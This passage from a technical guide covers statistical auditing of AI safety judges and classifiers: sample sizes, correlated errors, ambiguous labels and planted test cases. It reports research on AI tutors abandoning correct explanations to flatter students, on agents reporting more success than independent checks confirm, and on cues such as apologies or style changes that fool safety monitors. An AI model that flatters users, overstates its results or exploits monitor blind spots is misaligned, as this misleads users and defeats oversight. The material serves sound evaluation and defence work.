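With n* at 200, ρ² at 0.7 and 2,000 items rated by the judge, 65 human reviews are enough. Having the judge rate more items helps less and less, because the number of human reviews needed can't fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. If the judge predicts human ratings poorly, with ρ² at 0.1 and n* at 100, doubling the judge's items from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews needed only from 95 to 92.

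This calculation needs an estimate of ρ² from a pilot or an earlier evaluation. If the estimate is too high, the team will collect too few reviews. For example, if the team plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, its 65 reviews will be worth about 126 ordinary ones instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

Kim also looks at dividing the reviews unequally between two groups of items. If each group has 500 items, with ρ² at 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, the design that needs the fewest reviews for n* = 200 uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. An equal division would need about 101 in total, so the unequal division reduces the number of reviews by only 7%. The largest reduction Kim reports is 12.9%.

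These savings are small because the groups in Kim's examples don't differ much. The variation that the judge can't predict is at most 4.5 times as large in one group as in the other. In the worked example, a team would need about 2,100 labels from a simple random sample to reach a standard error of half a point without a judge. With the group rates as predictions, it would need 1,110 random labels. Neyman allocation, which divides the labels unequally between the groups, would reduce that to about 520, a saving of more than half.

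### Ranking several systems

A design that estimates each system's score more accurately can still be worse at finding the best system. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this on the 19 question-answering systems with 250 labels per system. Dividing labels by predicted variation gave a lower error than proportional sampling for 13 systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, it chose the wrong winner in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling.

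A ranking depends on the differences between systems. For two estimated scores a and b,

variance of (a − b) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

If two systems answer the same questions and people label the same subset for both, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels when the scores are compared. Dividing labels differently for each system reduces this overlap. In the test with 250 labels, the lost overlap accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance between pairs of systems. For the winner and its closest rivals, though, larger errors in the individual scores mattered more.

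A team that wants to choose between chatbots should therefore label each chatbot's replies to the same requests wherever it can. If it has complete labels from an earlier comparison, it can draw repeated samples from them and count how often each design leads to the right choice.

### Cases with no single right label

All the methods so far assume that every case has one correct label. If a case remains ambiguous after the team has clarified the rule, a standard error doesn't capture the uncertainty, because more labels won't settle the case. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead:

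lowest rate = clearly harmful cases / all cases

highest rate = (clearly harmful cases + ambiguous cases) / all cases

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 cases and finds 60 that are clearly harmful and 100 that are ambiguous. The rate of harmful cases is between 6% and 16%, depending on how people resolve the ambiguous ones. A majority vote would produce a single figure in that range, but it would hide that the figure depends on who voted.

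Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a case as ambiguous whenever the reviewer can't rule out a defensible second answer. Marking too many cases widens the range unnecessarily, while marking too few can leave the right answer outside it. If most cases are ambiguous, the range will be too wide to use, and the team should go back to the rule.

People don't have to check every case for ambiguity. The team can use disagreement among AI models as a first guess, have people review a random subset, and correct the guess:

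corrected ambiguity = Â + (S/π) × (A − Â)

Here Â is the models' guess, A is the reviewer's finding, S is 1 for a reviewed case and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance of review. Suppose the models mark 120 of 1,000 cases as ambiguous. In a random sample of 200 cases, the models mark 24 and the reviewer marks 20, a difference of 4. Each reviewed case represents five of the 1,000, so the corrected total is 120 − 5 × 4 = 100.

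Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. They reviewed a random 200 of about 4,500 segments and classified 24 as ambiguous. Two standard analyses, which gave every segment a single label, produced much more precise estimates than the method did. But different defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. A safety team could have the same problem if it compares two chatbots whose harm rates differ by less than their share of ambiguous replies.

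### What to report for each stratum

Suppose the team with 500 labels used Neyman allocation and let people mark exchanges as ambiguous. Its report could contain this table.

| Group | Exchanges | Labels | Clearly harmful | Ambiguous | Points added to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed safe | 9,000 | 297 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Split | 800 | 183 | 55 | 37 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Agreed unsafe | 200 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1.9 |
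| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 75 | 37 | 4.6 to 6.2 |

The range of 4.6% to 6.2% comes only from the ambiguous exchanges, so the team should add a confidence interval at each end for sampling error.

With these counts, readers can adapt the estimate to different traffic. If split exchanges rise from 8% to 12% of traffic and agreed-safe ones fall to 86%, the same rates within each group give an overall range of 5.8% to 8.2%. This works only if the kinds of exchange within each group haven't changed.

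Each group also needs its own interval. One harmful exchange among 297 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.9%, so the agreed-safe group could add up to 1.7 points to the overall rate. The usual standard error formula is unreliable with so few harmful exchanges. At a true rate of 0.5%, a sample of 297 contains none about 23% of the time. The formula would then treat the group's rate as exactly zero and give an overall standard error of about 0.31 points instead of 0.48. An exact binomial interval avoids this, but bounding rare errors that the signals share requires labeling more of the agreed cases.

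The team should also report how it formed the groups, which versions of the judge, classifier and rule it used, and whether it fixed the number of labels per group before seeing any results. If it used a pilot to set those numbers, it should explain how it used the pilot labels in the final estimate, since the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow.

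## Auditing the cases on which all signals agree

Most traffic falls into the group where all the signals agree, and teams rarely check it. When two signals give opposite verdicts on a case with one right answer, one of them must be wrong, so a person who settles the case will always correct an error. When they agree, they may both be right or both wrong, and no one can tell which from the verdicts alone.

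### Why signals make the same mistake

Suppose two AI judges are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If they are nearly always wrong on the same cases, the figure is close to 10%. For two judges with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors,

share of cases on which both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The table applies this to 1,000 cases.

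| Correlation between errors | Splits | Agreed cases | Errors among agreed cases | Error rate among agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 144 | 856 | 28 | 3.3% |
| 0.56 | 79 | 921 | 60 | 6.6% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 982 | 91 | 9.3% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row, but they disagree less often as the correlation rises. A team that measured quality by the disagreement rate would prefer the last row, where 91 errors would remain even if people settled every disagreement.

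Two signals may make the same error because they have similar training data, respond to the same surface cue, such as a polite tone, or lack the same context. If a user writes "My date mustn't notice" and then "Will it dissolve in yoghurt?", two signals based only on the last message will probably both mark it safe.

The signals may share a mistaken rule. Alloula and colleagues found that their judges mostly kept to a boundary learned in training. They point out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a standard list of 13 hazard categories, so judges from these companies may share such a boundary.

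Annotators share mistakes too, and a majority vote among three can't correct a mistake that two of them make. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most annotators and most AI judges disagreed about a user's intent. Annotators had often judged a request against a neighbouring category instead of the one they were asked about, or had flagged a death threat with no identifiable target.

### How strongly AI judges' errors are correlated

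Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI judges from seven model families label 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

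For these nine judges, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, because ChaosNLI contains many pairs on which people disagree.

The strongest models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, instead of 0.6%. On PKU-SafeRLHF,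 a safety collection, the correlation was 0.60, and the three judges' majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

Wrong reference labels inflate these correlations, because good judges all appear to err wherever the label is wrong. If 3% of labels are wrong, two judges that each err independently 5% of the time will appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation. But their ten judges were weaker, wrong 37% of the time, and a few wrong labels matter less for such judges. Kohli avoided the newer test set that Hossain and colleagues used, because AI models had produced some of its reference labels. A team that measures this correlation should therefore have people reread a sample of the shared errors to check the labels.

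Choosing judges from different developers helps less than earlier work suggested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Newer studies support the link with accuracy more than the link with developer. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.42 between strong judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Pairing a strong judge with a small open-weight one gave a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were wrong about a third of the time, so most disagreements would be the small judges' mistakes.

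A large panel does help if people read every case on which it isn't unanimous. The majority of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on 280 pairs, but the panel was unanimous on only 29 of them. The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) are similar. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of its questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%, so at most about a tenth of the majority's errors were unanimous. However, this approach requires a lot of reading, because Kohli's judges split on 68% of the pairs.

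### Irrelevant features that mislead judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 AI judges with five changes that should not affect a safety verdict: an added apology, a made-up source, a closing offer of help, longer wording and a different order of the two replies. In one test, each judge compared a reply with the same reply with an apology added at the start. The right answer was a tie, but nine of the 11 judges favoured the version with the apology, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. When the two replies came from different chatbots, adding an apology to one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

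Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more robust. Safe replies often begin with an apology, so a judge that relies on apologies can match human labels on ordinary data. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Those judges date from 2024 or earlier. More recently, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight safety judges by adding irrelevant text to replies. Most barely changed their verdicts, but one changed about 20% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". The same model changed 1.7% with a grading prompt limited to usable harmful content.

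The weaknesses that Zhou and colleagues found mostly differed between judges, so a second judge would often have disagreed with the first. A feature that causes the same error in several signals is more dangerous because the signals then agree on the wrong label. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that one change of writing style raised the miss rates of three safety classifiers by 12 to 24 percentage points. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), all seven safety judges missed most unsafe answers written in one form, although most of the judges caught several other forms more often.

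A judge may also share errors with the chatbot it grades. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap and found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A developer that grades a chatbot with a closely related model may therefore miss errors both models make.

### What an audit of AI tutors found

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested AI tutors for sycophancy, meaning that they abandon a correct explanation when a student presses them to agree with a mistake. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as tutors and wrote 4,529 usable replies, and both models judged every reply. They agreed on 3,999 and disagreed on 530. The researchers labelled all 530 disagreements and a random 100 of the agreed replies, 98 of which were usable.

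The paper counts 639 sycophantic replies, of which 520 came from replies on which the judges split and 10 from the audit of agreed replies. The other 109 must be replies that both judges flagged, which leaves about 3,890 replies in the agreed pool that both judges passed.

| Judges' verdicts | Replies | Usable human labels | Found sycophantic | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 530 | 530 | 520 | 520 |
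| Both passed the reply | about 3,890 | 98 | 10 | about 400 |
| Both flagged the reply | about 109 | 0 | – | about 109 |

The audit overturned 10 of 98 verdicts, or 10.2%. Applied to all 3,890 replies that both judges had passed, that rate implies about 400 missed sycophantic replies (95% range roughly 220 to 690), or about three for every four sycophantic ones among the replies on which the judges split. The paper's overall sycophancy rate of 14.1% includes the 10 that the audit found but not the rest of the estimated 400. Including those would raise the rate to about 23%, with a range of 19% to 29%.

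Reading the splits still found individual failures fastest, at 98 per 100 labels compared with 10 per 100 among the agreed replies. But the Claude judge alone had flagged nearly all of the splits, and 50 labels would have been enough to show that it was usually right. If the researchers had used the other 480 labels on replies that both judges had passed, and found the same error rate, the range would have narrowed to about 300 to 490.

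The 10% figure may not apply elsewhere. The benchmark is designed to provoke sycophancy, so ordinary tutoring would probably contain less of it. The researchers also labelled the replies themselves, and if they were stricter than the judges, some of the ten would be due to a different threshold rather than an oversight.

The GPT-5.2 judge may also have favoured its own model. It flagged none of the 322 GPT-5.2 replies that were finally labelled sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci think the judge's high threshold is the main reason, because it also missed 200 of 210 sycophantic replies from Claude. But those 210 seem to exclude the replies that both judges had flagged. Of all 317 Claude replies finally labelled sycophantic, the GPT-5.2 judge caught about 117, or 37%. This difference doesn't prove favouritism, because Claude's failures were often of a different type and may have been easier to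 spot.

Other audits have found very different errors. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two authors labelled 200 replies without seeing the automated labels, and overturned 13 of the judge's 100 "safe" verdicts but only one of its 100 "unsafe" ones. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that, in a stratified random sample of 185 replies, two judges each missed one unsafe reply and wrongly flagged six or seven safe ones. A team can't assume that another project's error rate applies to its own signals, so it needs to audit them.

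### A random sample and the rule of three

An audit should start with two random samples, one of cases that every signal marks as safe and one of cases that every signal marks as unsafe. Reviewers should not see the verdicts. Mixing in other cases also helps, because someone who reads hundreds of harmless exchanges in a row may stop looking for harm.

Suppose a share p of the agreed cases is wrong. The chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that the sample hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

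p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, the error rate is probably below about 1%. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without an error. If reviewers do find errors among 300 cases, the upper limit rises to 1.6% for one error, 2.1% for two and 2.6% for three. These limits assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, finding none in 300 cases gives a limit of 1.25%.

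The limit also shows how high a team might reasonably set its guess for the agreed group in a Neyman allocation.

For rare harms, even 3,000 clean cases may be too few. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If both signals missed every such message, a random sample of 3,000 agreed-safe messages would still contain none of them 22% of the time.

### A signal of a different kind

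Human reviewers can repeat the signals' mistakes if they read the same incomplete text, so part of the audit should rely on other evidence. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) checked AI agents' conversions of database code against a real database. They could show that 108 of the 216 converted units were correct. The other 108 were not necessarily wrong, but the researchers conclude that a system can report more success than an independent check confirms.

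A chatbot's safety is harder to check by running a test, so a team can use complaints, appeals from users whose requests were blocked, and specialists who read whole conversations. Complaints and appeals can reveal a kind of error but not how common it is, because they aren't a random sample. An automated signal can also help if it works differently from the others, like the probe in Anthropic's later constitutional classifiers.

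### Planted cases with known answers

A team can measure how often its signals miss a rare harm, without searching millions of messages, by planting cases whose right answers it already knows. Suppose it plants 300 realistic messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, and each is flagged by at least one signal. By the rule of three, the share of such messages that both signals miss is probably below about 1%. If such messages make up 0.05% of traffic, shared misses are below about 5 per million messages. A random sample of 3,000 messages with no shared misses could only set a limit of about 1,000 per million.

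This holds only if the planted messages resemble real ones. The results should also be reported separately for each kind of case. If a planted set contains ten kinds in equal numbers and both signals miss every case of one kind, they can still catch 90% of the set.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate judges' accuracy and shared mistakes before relying on their votes, and their own methods need about 100 labelled cases. If two judges are both wrong on 5% of cases, a sample of 100 would contain about five shared errors, whereas independent judges would probably have none or one. A sample of this size is enough to detect a strong dependence but not to measure it well, because five shared errors in 100 cases are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

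Some planted cases need no new human labels. A team can add irrelevant text to replies it has already labelled, as Zhou and colleagues did, and count each change from a correct verdict as an error. Grynets and colleagues run a "null agent" check, in which an agent that does nothing should fail. If it passes, the evaluation is faulty. A team can test a safety judge in the same way with empty or meaningless replies, none of which should count as help with a harmful request.

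### Fresh cases and deliberate evasion

Planted cases cover only the problems that someone has imagined. Researchers call a classifier's confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs. It confidently labels a light-furred dog as a cat, so a search of its least confident cases could miss the error.

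*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) proposes a guided search through cases where the model is confident. The search balances exploring different groups of these cases against returning to groups where people have already found errors. A team could use this search after its random sample. It would find more errors per label, but only the random sample gives a simple estimate of how common errors are.

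Fresh cases should come from sources that the signals have not learned from, such as user reports, recent slang, new product features and newly added languages. In Alloula and colleagues' test on recent slang and events, about a quarter of the words were missing from a large collection of web text, compared with about 3% in their multilingual prompts. Judges trained on similar web text will tend not to have seen those words either, so they may misread the same prompts. Each audit needs new cases because future models may learn from the old ones.

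Auditing these cases is more urgent when people try to evade the classifier. They look for requests that it scores as safe with high confidence, and they can keep trying until one gets through. Their failed attempts may appear among the flagged or disputed cases, but a successful one can score far below the threshold, where boundary sampling won't find it. A random sample is also unlikely to include it if such users are rare. Reviewers can look for these misses among exchanges that passed every signal but came from accounts the signals had flagged shortly before. When they find a new kind of miss, the team can search past traffic for similar cases and add some of them to the planted set.
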